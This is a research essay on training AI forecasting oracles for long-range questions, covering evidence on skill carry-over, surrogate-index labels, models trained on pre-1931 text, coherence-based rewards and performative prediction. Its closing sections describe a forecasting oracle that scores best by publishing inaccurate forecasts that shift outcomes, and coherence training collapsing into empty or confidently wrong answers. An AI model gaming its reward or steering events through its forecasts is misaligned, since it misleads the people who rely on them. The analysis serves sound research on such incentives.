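The case against carryover is that distant outcomes depend on slow causes that barely matter next year. Suppose the country's main ally is gradually losing interest in defending it. The annual risk might stay at 2% for ten years and then rise to 6%, which makes the 25-year chance 68%. A forecaster who foresees the rise and one who doesn't would earn identical scores on one-year questions for a decade.

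### What people's forecasts show

Few old forecasts are usable as evidence on this question. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, such as one from 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and often nobody planned to check their answers. Most studies also didn't compare the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the current trend, to show how hard the questions were.

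Even precise forecasts were hard to score. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 who would be employed in 1990 at 55.2%. A study that Muehlhauser commissioned marked it incorrect, partly because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. The true figure for 1990 was 58.5%, so the forecast was nearly right. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, decided to keep recording long-range forecasts about its own grants so that it would eventually have better data to study.

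Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) avoids most of these problems. Experts gave probabilities for clearly defined outcomes, such as whether a party would keep its majority, both inside and outside their own fields. In the results that Muehlhauser quotes, "short-term" means one or two years and "long-term" usually means three to five. Accuracy fell only slightly at long range, but experts lost their small lead over non-experts. Experts' forecasts in their own fields accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes at short range and 13% at long range, compared with about 14% and 13% for non-experts.

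According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, Tetlock also found that individuals who did better at short range did better at long range. This is direct evidence of carry-over, but mostly over five years or less. Tetlock's later tournaments also suggest carry-over, over a shorter span. At 375 days before a question closed, superforecasters could tell which events would happen about as well as they could at 125 days, while ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance.

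The longest record comes from a small side project. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Participants estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance.

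The base-rate column in the table shows the Brier score a forecaster would get by giving every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that turned out to happen. Nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Subject and range | Share that happened | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
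| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Scores get worse with range partly because more events have had time to happen, so it is more informative to compare them with the base rate's scores. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' loss was lower than the base rate's by about two thirds at ten years and by half at 25. On borders, where specialists had no advantage over anyone else, forecasters' loss was lower than the base rate's by about a third at five and ten years and by about an eighth at 25. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters who do better early on also lose accuracy more slowly.

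The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the ranges overlap. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, a year after the second round of forecasts, so anyone who expected it gets credit at all three ranges. Counting the two rounds separately, there were five cases in which a listed country went nuclear within 25 years, and only one, North Korea in the 1988 round, came more than ten years after the forecast. The study is therefore mostly a test of the first decade, though specialists deserve some credit for the countries that never went nuclear, to which they gave an average 25-year chance of 9%, compared with the non-specialists' 13%.

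Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to these scores and extended it. On that curve, nuclear specialists would still do better than answering 50% on questions a century out, while border forecasters would lose that advantage soon after 50 years. Three ranges are too few to support such a long projection. Answering 50% is also easy to beat when events are rare. Giving every country a zero chance of going nuclear scored 0.12 at 25 years, better than the 0.25 for answering 50%.

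People didn't reliably apply even the arithmetic of steady risk to longer periods. A 20% chance over five years becomes 67% over 25 if the risk stays the same. Most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance over five years raised their estimate for the longer period by less than a steady risk would imply. A falling risk would justify their answers, but Tetlock and colleagues doubt that it explains them.

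### Do accurate forecasters agree about the distant future?

If short-range skill carries over, we might expect accurate forecasters to lean towards the same long-range views. One check is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and four months of discussion hardly moved either group (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

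The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions was nearly uncorrelated with estimates of various risks by 2100. Tetlock's 1997 data show a similar pattern. Nuclear specialists gave a lower chance of nuclear war within ten years than non-specialists did (5% against 13%), but the two groups gave nearly the same chance for the next hundred years (40% and 42%).

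Skill may still carry over despite these results, because nobody knows which estimates for 2100 are right. Accuracy on 38 questions is also a rough measure of skill, and individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the trend.

The two groups had about equal overall scores, but their accuracy differed by subject. Superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to the progress AI made on four tests, while specialists gave it 24.6%. A developer who wants labels for long-range questions about AI may learn more from forecasters' record on AI questions than from their overall accuracy. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

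### AI forecasters at different ranges

The record for AI forecasters is much shorter. ForecastBench includes questions about some quantities at ranges from 7 days to 10 years, but *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* could use only the 7-, 30- and 90-day answers from two rounds in autumn 2025. The ten-year answers from those rounds will come in 2035.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models' forecasts with those of prediction markets at different times before events resolve. Both became more accurate as resolution approached. Some models beat the market at longer lead times, but the market overtook them shortly before resolution because it absorbed breaking news faster. Training a model on forecasts made just before resolution would therefore reward it partly for keeping up with the news, which doesn't help it answer a question about 2060.

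Simulated worlds allow longer ranges, at least in game time. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a game in which several civilizations compete. They paused games at turn 60, gave models a report on the game so far, and asked about later turns. The average Brier score of nine models rose from 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for questions 210 turns ahead, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

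A rising loss could mean that the models were getting worse or that the games were becoming less predictable. In an expanded version of *ForecastBench-Sim* from November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) separated the two by replaying each game 1,000 times from the same point with different random events. They took the share of replays in which an event happened as its true chance q, and scored each forecast f by the avoidable part of its Brier loss, (f − q)². Real history can't be replayed, which is why Tetlock and colleagues also recommend simulations.

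When 24 models forecast quantities in the game Freeciv, their avoidable error more than doubled between turn 90 and turn 210. The models expected too little growth. They gave values that outcomes should have exceeded no more than 25% of the time, but 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded them 56% of the time. Lee, Merrill and colleagues found the same mistake in forecasts of past measles cases in the United States.

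The distant future of these games was at least partly predictable. A simple rule that added the typical change from other games to the current figure had an avoidable error of 0.070, compared with 0.402 for the best model. Most quantities grow strongly after turn 60, and the rule used data from complete games, while the models had only a report of the opening. This fits the view that long-range forecasts depend on slow processes that a forecaster has to learn about separately.

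The gap was smaller in a city simulator, where 11 of the 24 models beat the same kind of rule. The average avoidable error in the simulator rose from 0.028 at three game years to 0.050 at ten. These experiments tested general-purpose models, so they don't show how much training on short-range questions from the same games would have helped at long range.

### Predicting the distant result from nearer ones

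A developer who doubts that skill carries over would rather reward long-range forecasts directly. Economists face a similar delay when they want to know whether a job-training program raises employment over many years. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang, in *The Surrogate Index* (2019), propose predicting the distant result from intermediate ones. Let Y be the distant result, S the intermediate results and X a person's characteristics at the start. From older records in which Y is already known, researchers estimate the index

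h(s, x) = the average of Y among people with S = s and X = x.

In a randomized trial, the estimated long-run effect is the average index in the group that received the program minus the average index in the group that didn't.

Suppose that in the older records, people who had a job after 18 months worked for 60% of a nine-year period, and everyone else worked for 30% of it. If the program raises the share of people with a job at 18 months from 40% to 50%, the average index rises from 42% to 45%. This gives an estimated effect of three percentage points after 18 months instead of nine years.

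The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the program affects Y only through S. Given a person's intermediate results and starting characteristics, knowing whether the person took part must not improve the prediction of Y. If the program only provided temporary jobs that ended after two years, the index would still show a gain of three points, but that gain would be false. The relationship between S and Y must also be the same in the trial as in the older records.

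Athey and colleagues applied the method to a job-training experiment in California. Employment figures from the first 18 months would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years. This is a favourable case, because early employment is closely related to later employment.

An oracle's developer could use the index as a label. Suppose that 60% of countries that build a uranium enrichment plant within five years test a bomb within twenty, compared with 10% of countries that don't. The developer could then score a twenty-year forecast after five years, using a label of 0.6 or 0.1. If a country has a 40% chance of building the plant, the label will average

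0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

This is also the country's true chance of testing a bomb, so the Brier score still favours an honest forecast.

But the index works only if the distant future depends on the next five years in the same way as it did in the past. An ally's fading interest might not affect the intermediate results, and then the label would not reflect the cause that makes the long-range question different. An estimate like the 60% would also be based on only a few cases, because few countries have ever tested a bomb.

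### Models that have read nothing recent

A developer can also avoid the wait by using a model trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. If no later text leaked into its training data, a developer can train it on past questions that resolve decades after the cut-off instead of months. For example, the model could forecast whether Britain will still govern India in 1950, and the developer could reward it immediately.

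So far, researchers have mainly measured the probability that such models assign to descriptions of later events. They report it as surprisal, the negative logarithm of that probability divided by the length of the text. Levine and colleagues did this for nearly 5,000 events. Surprisal rose after the cut-off, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from 1700 to 1913 and tested it on 2,344 events. Its surprisal was also higher for events after its cut-off, while that of a modern model stayed comparatively flat.

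A model's surprise at a text is a poor substitute for a forecast, because it also depends on wording. A model might give a high probability to people reaching the moon and still give a low one to the word "astronaut". *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off, gives another reason for caution. Surprise at later years also rose in other models of older text, including one whose training collection contained a chronicle used in the test.

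Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting accuracy declines at longer ranges. Apparently nobody has published scored long-range probability forecasts from such a model, or trained one on long-range questions.

One obstacle is that later facts can leak into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. An earlier version of talkie could name the US president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed, and the current one has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps and editorial notes from their texts. They also trained their model to follow instructions using answers built almost entirely from words in the historical sources, because answers written freely by a modern model would have brought in modern ideas.

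These models are also weak. On a test of easy science questions, talkie got 56% right and the 1913 model 43%, while a modern model with only 4 billion parameters got 77%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

More recent cut-offs would shorten the available range but make the questions more like today's. Luo and colleagues mention families of models, built mainly for finance, with a separate model for each yearly cut-off from 2000 to 2024. A model with a 2005 cut-off could make twenty-year forecasts that can already be checked. Lee, Yang and colleagues, who compared market prices with outcomes as labels, suggest using older general-purpose models for a similar reason. The stated cut-offs of these older models need checking, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that a model's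 knowledge can extend a few months past the official date.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A capable model with a 1930 cut-off would allow a direct test. A developer could make three copies and leave one without further training. The short-range copy would train on questions from 1931 to 1950 that resolved within 90 days. The long-range copy would train on questions from the same years with ranges of up to twenty years. All three would then read the news up to 1950 and forecast events up to 1970.

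If the short-range copy kept most of its advantage over the untrained one at twenty years, and the long-range copy did no better, training on short-range questions would be enough. If the short-range copy's advantage vanished within a few years while the long-range copy still forecast well, the model could learn long-range forecasting but would need separate training for it. If no copy beat the base rate at twenty years, either the events were unpredictable from what people knew in 1950 or the model was too weak to predict them.

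The longest questions should cover only events in the second decade, so that a correct short-range forecast doesn't count again at long range, as it did with Pakistan. The questions should also come from newspapers of the time, because a modern writer would tend to ask about things that turned out to matter.

Even thousands of questions would cover only one stretch of history, in which the same wars and booms affect many answers. If the scores on 1,000 questions had a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average would be about as reliable as an average over ten independent questions. The developer would therefore need to repeat the experiment with other cut-offs, such as 1880 and 1900. The developer could also run the comparison in simulated worlds such as Freeciv, where each new game is a separate history, although the results might not hold for real politics.

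## Can coherence replace accuracy as a reward?

If skill on short-range questions doesn't carry over to long-range ones, a developer needs some other reward for answers about 2060. Coherence is an obvious candidate, because a program can compute today the arbitrage profit those answers would allow. People who recommend it may believe that coherent forecasters tend to be accurate, that making a forecaster's answers coherent makes them more accurate, or that coherence alone can train an oracle. Experiments mostly support the first claim. However, enforcing coherence has added little accuracy, and training for it has sometimes produced coherent but useless answers.

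### Coherent forecasters are usually more accurate

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built from eight language models on questions that resolved between May and August 2024. Some questions came from forecasting platforms, and a model wrote the others from news articles. In the paper's two main plots, the correlation between a forecaster's incoherence and its Brier score was 0.85 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions.

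The plots use different measures of incoherence, which exaggerates the contrast. The 0.49 for the news questions is based on arbitrage profit, which gave 0.62 on the platform questions. The 0.85 for the platform questions is based on a statistical measure, which gave 0.66 on the news questions. This measure compares a forecaster's answers with those of an imaginary forecaster who simulates the world many times and reports how often each event happens.

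Some checks tracked accuracy much more closely than others. When inconsistency was measured by arbitrage profit, the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation check had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that contradicted themselves more were, if anything, more accurate. General ability explains part of the pattern, since error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores.

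Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match when 15 models forecast next-day stock returns, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and the Brier score. Average arbitrage profits varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Incoherence clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, but the Brier score clearly separated only 32. A coherence test can therefore tell models apart with far less data than an accuracy test, although the differences it detects may not reflect forecasting skill.

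The measure also changes for reasons unrelated to skill. Irrelevant remarks from the user, such as a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, raised one model's incoherence by up to a factor of about ten. Asking the same model all 14 questions about a stock in one message almost eliminated its incoherence, though the message added no information about the stock. Adding a news headline about the company made its answers less coherent, so a developer who chose prompts for coherence might leave out the news. Its incoherence stayed between 0.007 and 0.008 for one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead, so the measure doesn't show whether the ten-year forecasts were worse than the two-year ones.

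A model can also look coherent because it is certain of everything. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports a median arbitrage profit of only 0.0001 for a model with 7 billion parameters, whose answers were nearly all close to 0 or 1. But the results varied widely by subject. When questions were negated or reworded, the model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. It gave confident but conflicting answers about which of two mountains was higher or which of two rivers was longer, with a median profit between 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5.

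Even where coherence and accuracy are correlated, accuracy may be producing the coherence. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster on outcomes and never rewarded it for coherence. Its coherence on questions running to 2028 still improved, by 44% on the arbitrage measure and 19% on the statistical measure. Training on true answers doesn't always have this effect. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on simple facts, and its accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 83%. But its answers about chains of comparisons (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C) became less coherent.

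### Why correcting the answers gains so little

Paleka and colleagues also built ArbitrageForecaster, a forecaster that corrects itself. It asks GPT-4o-mini a question and a related one, such as its negation. It then calculates the coherent prices that would earn an arbitrageur the largest guaranteed profit, and answers the original question with its corrected price. Repeating the procedure up to four times made the answers more coherent on the checks used for the correction, but didn't reliably improve their coherence on other checks or their accuracy.

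This doesn't contradict the theorem about the nearest coherent answers, which guarantees a lower total loss but not a better answer to any particular question. We can't tell from the numbers alone which of two conflicting answers to trust.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.1 on real questions. It had a Brier score of 0.152 on questions from ForecastBench and 0.176 on the negations of those questions. Its two answers to each pair should have added up to 1, and the squared gap averaged 0.047. If a program replaced each forecast with the average of that forecast and the one implied by its negation, both versions of the question would end up with the same Brier score:

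(0.152 + 0.176)/2 − 0.047/4 ≈ 0.152.

The total loss falls, so the theorem holds. But all of the improvement is on the negated questions, which nobody needed answered, and the original forecasts are no better. Yuan and colleagues also used lists of rival outcomes and series of thresholds, such as a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and by at least 5%. With these included, moving to the nearest coherent answers lowered the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%.

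Their own method does better because it uses the reasoning behind the forecasts. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes roughly six related questions, and GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers them all separately. A 35-billion-parameter model then reads all the forecasts in the group, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revises them. Its training loss has three parts of roughly equal weight: the Brier score on questions that have resolved, a penalty for incoherence, and a penalty for moving far from the original forecasts.

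Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 1,587 questions, all published after the release of the model they trained. The table shows changes relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and a larger fall is better in every column.

| Method | Brier score | Error in sums that should equal 100% | Error in the order of thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
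| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten attempts at one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten forecasts, no training | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent answers, no training | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its answers coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Reading the reasoning accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Removing the penalty for incoherence made no measurable difference to accuracy, and ten attempts at the same question worked about as well as related questions. The simple average of ten forecasts was not significantly less accurate than the full method. When GPT-5.1 was told to make its answers agree, they agreed perfectly, but this approach was the least accurate.

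The penalty removed most of the remaining contradictions without reducing accuracy. This is useful in policy advice, because a legislator can't act on two forecasts that contradict each other.

### Training for coherence can produce empty answers

Useless answers can be coherent, so penalizing a model for incoherence may teach it whichever coherent answers are easiest to learn, such as a probability of 50% for every question.

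This happened in Dragonevskiy's experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. One version learned only from true answers to simple facts. Another was also penalized when its answers to a statement and its negation didn't add up to 1, or when its answer changed between the Russian and English forms of a question. The penalty equaled the profit a bettor could make from the inconsistency. Despite also learning true facts, this version collapsed in two of its four runs. Probing revealed two kinds of failure: answers of 50% to everything, and extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

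Dragonevskiy then added an anchor, a Brier loss that pulled the model's answer towards the truth for each statement in the coherence penalty whose truth was known. Statements about invented people and places had no anchor, because 50% is the honest answer for them.

| Training | Runs | Incoherence on negations | Incoherence between languages | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on chains of comparisons |
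|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| True facts | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| True facts and coherence | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| True facts, coherence and anchor | 10 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

With the anchor, eight of ten runs stayed healthy, one got clearly worse, and one narrowly missed the required accuracy. The anchor may not fully explain these results, because Dragonevskiy also reduced the weight of the coherence penalty and kept the best version from each run, judged partly by its accuracy on known facts. The lower weight wasn't essential, since four anchored runs at the original weight reached 95% on chains of comparisons. But choosing the best version may have helped, and like the anchor, it requires true answers.

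The same settings worked less well on a model with 7 billion parameters. One run in four collapsed, with 51% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. In a follow-up with only two runs per change, halving the coherence penalty or strengthening the anchor prevented this. A developer tuning these weights on questions about 2060 would have no outcomes with which to detect a collapse into confident errors.

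Dragonevskiy also tested the kind of adversary suggested both by Andrews and by Paleka and colleagues. A small network learned to choose bets from a list in which half were based on false logical relationships. It eventually placed 75% of its stake on the bets based on true relationships, and the model it trained became about as coherent as before. But accuracy on chains of comparisons averaged only 74%, so a better search for contradictions doesn't remove the need for an anchor.

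The anchor can't replace the coherence penalty either. A version with the anchor but no penalty was no more consistent between the two languages than one trained only on facts. Dragonevskiy traces this kind of inconsistency to learning from text by people who disagree. Suppose half the writers in the training data think a carbon tax would have cut emissions more than subsidies, and half think the opposite. If 80% of the text in economists' jargon comes from the first group and 80% of the plain text from the second, a model that predicts text perfectly will give the carbon tax an 80% chance of having been better when asked in jargon and a 20% chance when asked in plain words. More text of the same kind won't change this. A coherence penalty would make the two answers agree, perhaps at 50%, but it wouldn't show which group is right.

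### Letting a model label its own questions

Some methods seem to train models successfully on coherence without true labels, but they use the word in a broader sense. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe internal coherence maximization, which searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds predictable from one another:

1. A program picks a few questions, typically eight, and gives them random labels.
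2. It picks another question and asks the model which label is most likely, given the questions labelled so far.
3. It fixes contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both being marked correct.
4. It keeps the new label if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the label, but does so less often as the search goes on.

The score adds up how predictable each label is from all the others and subtracts a penalty for every contradiction. The program can return to earlier questions, so it can replace bad initial labels. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

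Training a model on its own labels worked almost as well as training it on true labels. Accuracy was 77.0% versus 78.1% at judging solutions to school mathematics problems, and 90.9% versus 92.0% on questions about common misconceptions.

Logical checks alone can't explain this, because they permit too many sets of labels. Wen and colleagues found that predictability mattered most, but the checks prevented some failures. When they removed the checks from a task about choosing the better of two replies, the search almost always ended with the same label on every comparison.

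The method draws out a concept that the model already has. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference and did no better than chance. Long-range forecasts may be more like the poem task than like school arithmetic problems. A pretrained model has seen many correct solutions to those problems, but no outcomes from 2060. A set of labels about that year might be predictable to the model because they all fit a popular story about the future.

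*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work, in which pretraining provides the missing supervision. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set. Searching for a coherent set therefore brings out regularities that the model has already learned from text.

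In a simplified version of one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, while 17.5% put mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, although 35% of people overall choose mustard for burgers and 35% choose ketchup for fries. The coherent pair is the most likely to be entirely right about a random person, but answering mustard and ketchup gets more of the two answers right on average (0.7 against 0.6). An oracle trained to give the most coherent account of 2060 could likewise choose the most likely scenario when separate forecasts would be more accurate.

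Qiu and colleagues tried their approach on school mathematics with a model of 1 billion parameters. Early versions sometimes collapsed, so they drew half of the new answers from the model's starting state, another kind of anchor. Accuracy then rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run, usually about halfway through, averaged 46%. Continuing to improve coherence therefore made the answers worse eventually, and a developer would need true answers to know when to stop.

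### How many true answers would an oracle need?

The number of true labels needed depends on how many coherent but wrong sets of answers training could produce. For comparison, Wen and colleagues used an older method that searches inside a network for a signal with opposite values for a statement and its negation. The method doesn't identify which value means "true", so they reported whichever interpretation was more accurate. A few true labels would usually be enough to identify the right one.

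Suppose instead that training could settle on any of 1,000 wrong but coherent pictures of the world, each mistaken about at least 10% of the questions a developer can check. Each wrong picture then has at most a 90% chance of matching a random true label. After 94 labels, the chance that any of the 1,000 pictures matches all of them is at most 1,000 × 0.9⁹⁴, or about 5%. Forecasts would need more labels, because a single outcome depends partly on luck. No number of labels would rule out a picture that was right about everything checkable and wrong only about later decades.

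Qiu and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for a system that balances fitting the true labels against coherence. Leaving out small terms, the share of answers it gets right is at least

1 − 2√(L/N),

where N is the number of true labels and L is the number of bits needed to describe all the right answers using the pretrained model's predictions. If the model typically gives each right answer a probability of about 70%, each takes half a bit, and 1,000 questions take 500. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy would then require 200,000 labels, far more than the number of questions. This is a worst-case bound, and practical methods need much less. But it does suggest that an oracle needs more true labels when the truth would surprise the pretrained model.

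They also conjecture that a developer should use about as many unlabelled questions as there were similar labelled examples in the model's earlier training, because too many would outweigh what the model learned from those examples. If this is right, a developer can't make up for a shortage of resolved ten-year questions by adding thousands of unresolved ones.

Labels on near questions can correct the answers to distant ones only if something connects the two. The tightest connection is between a question and its negation. Yuan and colleagues gave their model no outcomes for the negated questions, but its Brier score on them improved by 20%, from 0.176 to 0.141.

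Coherence puts looser limits on forecasts over different periods. Suppose an oracle has learned from outcomes that countries of a certain kind have a 10% chance of testing a nuclear weapon within five years. Coherence requires its 25-year forecast to be at least 10%. If the risk stayed constant, the forecast would be 41%, but 15% and 90% are just as coherent. The developer could add conditional questions about what happens after the first five years, but the answers to those are long-range forecasts too.

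Labels from near-term events might still help if forecasting skill carries over to longer ranges. Training on events that had already resolved made OpenForecaster more coherent on questions running to 2028, which hints that some skill carries over. But this shows only that the model's distant forecasts agree better with one another, and they could all share the same error, such as an underestimate of how fast ice sheets melt.

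## How to score a forecast that changes what it forecasts

A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event predicted. An oracle's forecast about ice sheets won't affect how they melt, but a forecast about people can affect what they do, because they can read it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books in a home to predict a student's success. Sometimes the prediction is meant to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that a timely prediction that someone will fall ill is meant to help prevent the illness.

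Hiding answers at random avoids the problem by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. But a regulator may need to know how likely a bank is to fail once depositors have seen the forecast. A scoring rule for that purpose has to reward honest forecasts of outcomes that the forecasts themselves influence.

### When the accurate forecast scores worst

Suppose a newspaper prints an oracle's forecast p that a bank will fail this quarter, and depositors react in a way that makes the real chance

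f = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Only one forecast matches the chance it produces, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Such a forecast is a fixed point. The expected Brier loss has the same two parts as before, one for inaccuracy and one for uncertainty about the outcome:

(p − f)² + f(1 − f) = 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p².

| Forecast | Real chance once printed | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected Brier loss |
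|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast has the worst score. The oracle can make the bank's fate more predictable, which cuts the loss from uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.09, and the resulting inaccuracy adds only 0.01.

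The forecasts of 0% and 100% score equally well, although the bank will probably survive the first and fail after the second. Depositors would also be better off with the inaccurate 0% than with the accurate 50%.

The logarithmic score has a similar flaw. It gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty if the event happens, but the forecasts with the best expected score are about 3.7% and 96.3%, which produce real chances of about 13% and 87%.

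### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem. For any such rule, readers could react so that exactly one forecast is accurate but a different forecast scores better. If readers' reactions vary smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

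The reason is that when an oracle moves its forecast a distance d from the accurate one, the loss from inaccuracy grows with d², but the loss from uncertainty usually changes in proportion to d. For a small enough d, the second effect is larger. Suppose a bank's real chance of failure is 0.24 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast, so depositors react only weakly. The accurate forecast is 30%, with an expected loss of 0.2100. A forecast of 23.3% produces a real chance of 28.7% and reduces the expected loss to 0.2073.

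Oesterheld and colleagues also limit the size of the error. For a yes/no question and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

|p − f| ≤ L × |p − 0.5|,

where L is the most that the real chance can change per unit of change in the forecast. For the second bank, L is 0.2 and the limit is 0.2 × 0.267, or 5.3 percentage points, which is exactly the gap between 23.3% and 28.7%. No forecast is more than 50 points from 50%, so the error can never exceed half of L. If L is 0.02, as it might be for a forecast that few people read, the error is at most one point, and a developer can safely ignore it.

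The error can be much larger when many people act on the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random patterns of influence on questions with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 from the real probabilities, measured as the square root of the summed squared gaps. The error depended more on how far the accurate forecast was from equal probabilities than on how strongly forecasts influenced events.

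For yes/no questions, a developer can make the error as small as they like by using a scoring rule that raises the stakes exponentially as the stated probability rises. For the first bank, one such rule makes 55% the best forecast, and the real chance is then 54%. But this rule penalises a small error near 67% about 600,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%, so a model trained on it might learn very little about the range where penalties are small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of precision has a similar imbalance.

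The rule still favours some accurate forecasts over others. In the earlier toy model, a rule whose stakes rise with the forecast would favour 90% over 10% and 60%. A developer could reverse the rule to favour 10%, but would need to know in advance whether a high or low forecast is safer. With three or more outcomes, such as a bank surviving, failing or selling itself to a rival, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but its model has only two outcomes and includes audits.

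### Settling at an accurate forecast

So far the oracle has picked whichever forecast scores best once its effects are included. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020, call such a forecast performatively optimal. They call a forecast performatively stable if no other forecast would score better against the outcomes that this one produces. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the accurate ones.

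Ordinary retraining can lead to a stable forecast. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks, and each quarter the developer retrains the oracle to match the last quarter's failure rate. If the first forecast is 20%, then 26% of the banks fail, so the next forecast is 26%. That leads to a failure rate of 30.8%, and after ten rounds the forecast is about 47%. It approaches the stable forecast of 50%, which scores worst of all, because retraining never compares the outcomes that different forecasts would cause.

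This process reliably settles if L is below 1. In the Covid example it never would, because the oracle would keep switching between forecasting an outbreak and forecasting none. If several forecasts are stable, the one it reaches depends on where it starts. In the earlier toy model, a first forecast below 60% leads to 10% and one above 60% leads to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think such an oracle would probably be safer than one that seeks the best score, since it isn't choosing among the stable forecasts to serve any goal. It could still reach the harmful one by accident.

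Two training algorithms can use the same scoring rule and push the forecast in opposite directions. One holds the outcome y fixed and computes the derivative of the loss (p − y)² with respect to the forecast p. This is 2(p − y), which averages 2(p − f). At a forecast of 40%, the first bank's real chance f is 42%, so the average is −0.04 and training raises the forecast towards 50%. The other algorithm computes the derivative of the expected loss, including how readers react to a change in the forecast. For the same bank, this is 0.6 − 1.2p, or +0.12 at 40%, so training lowers the forecast towards 0.

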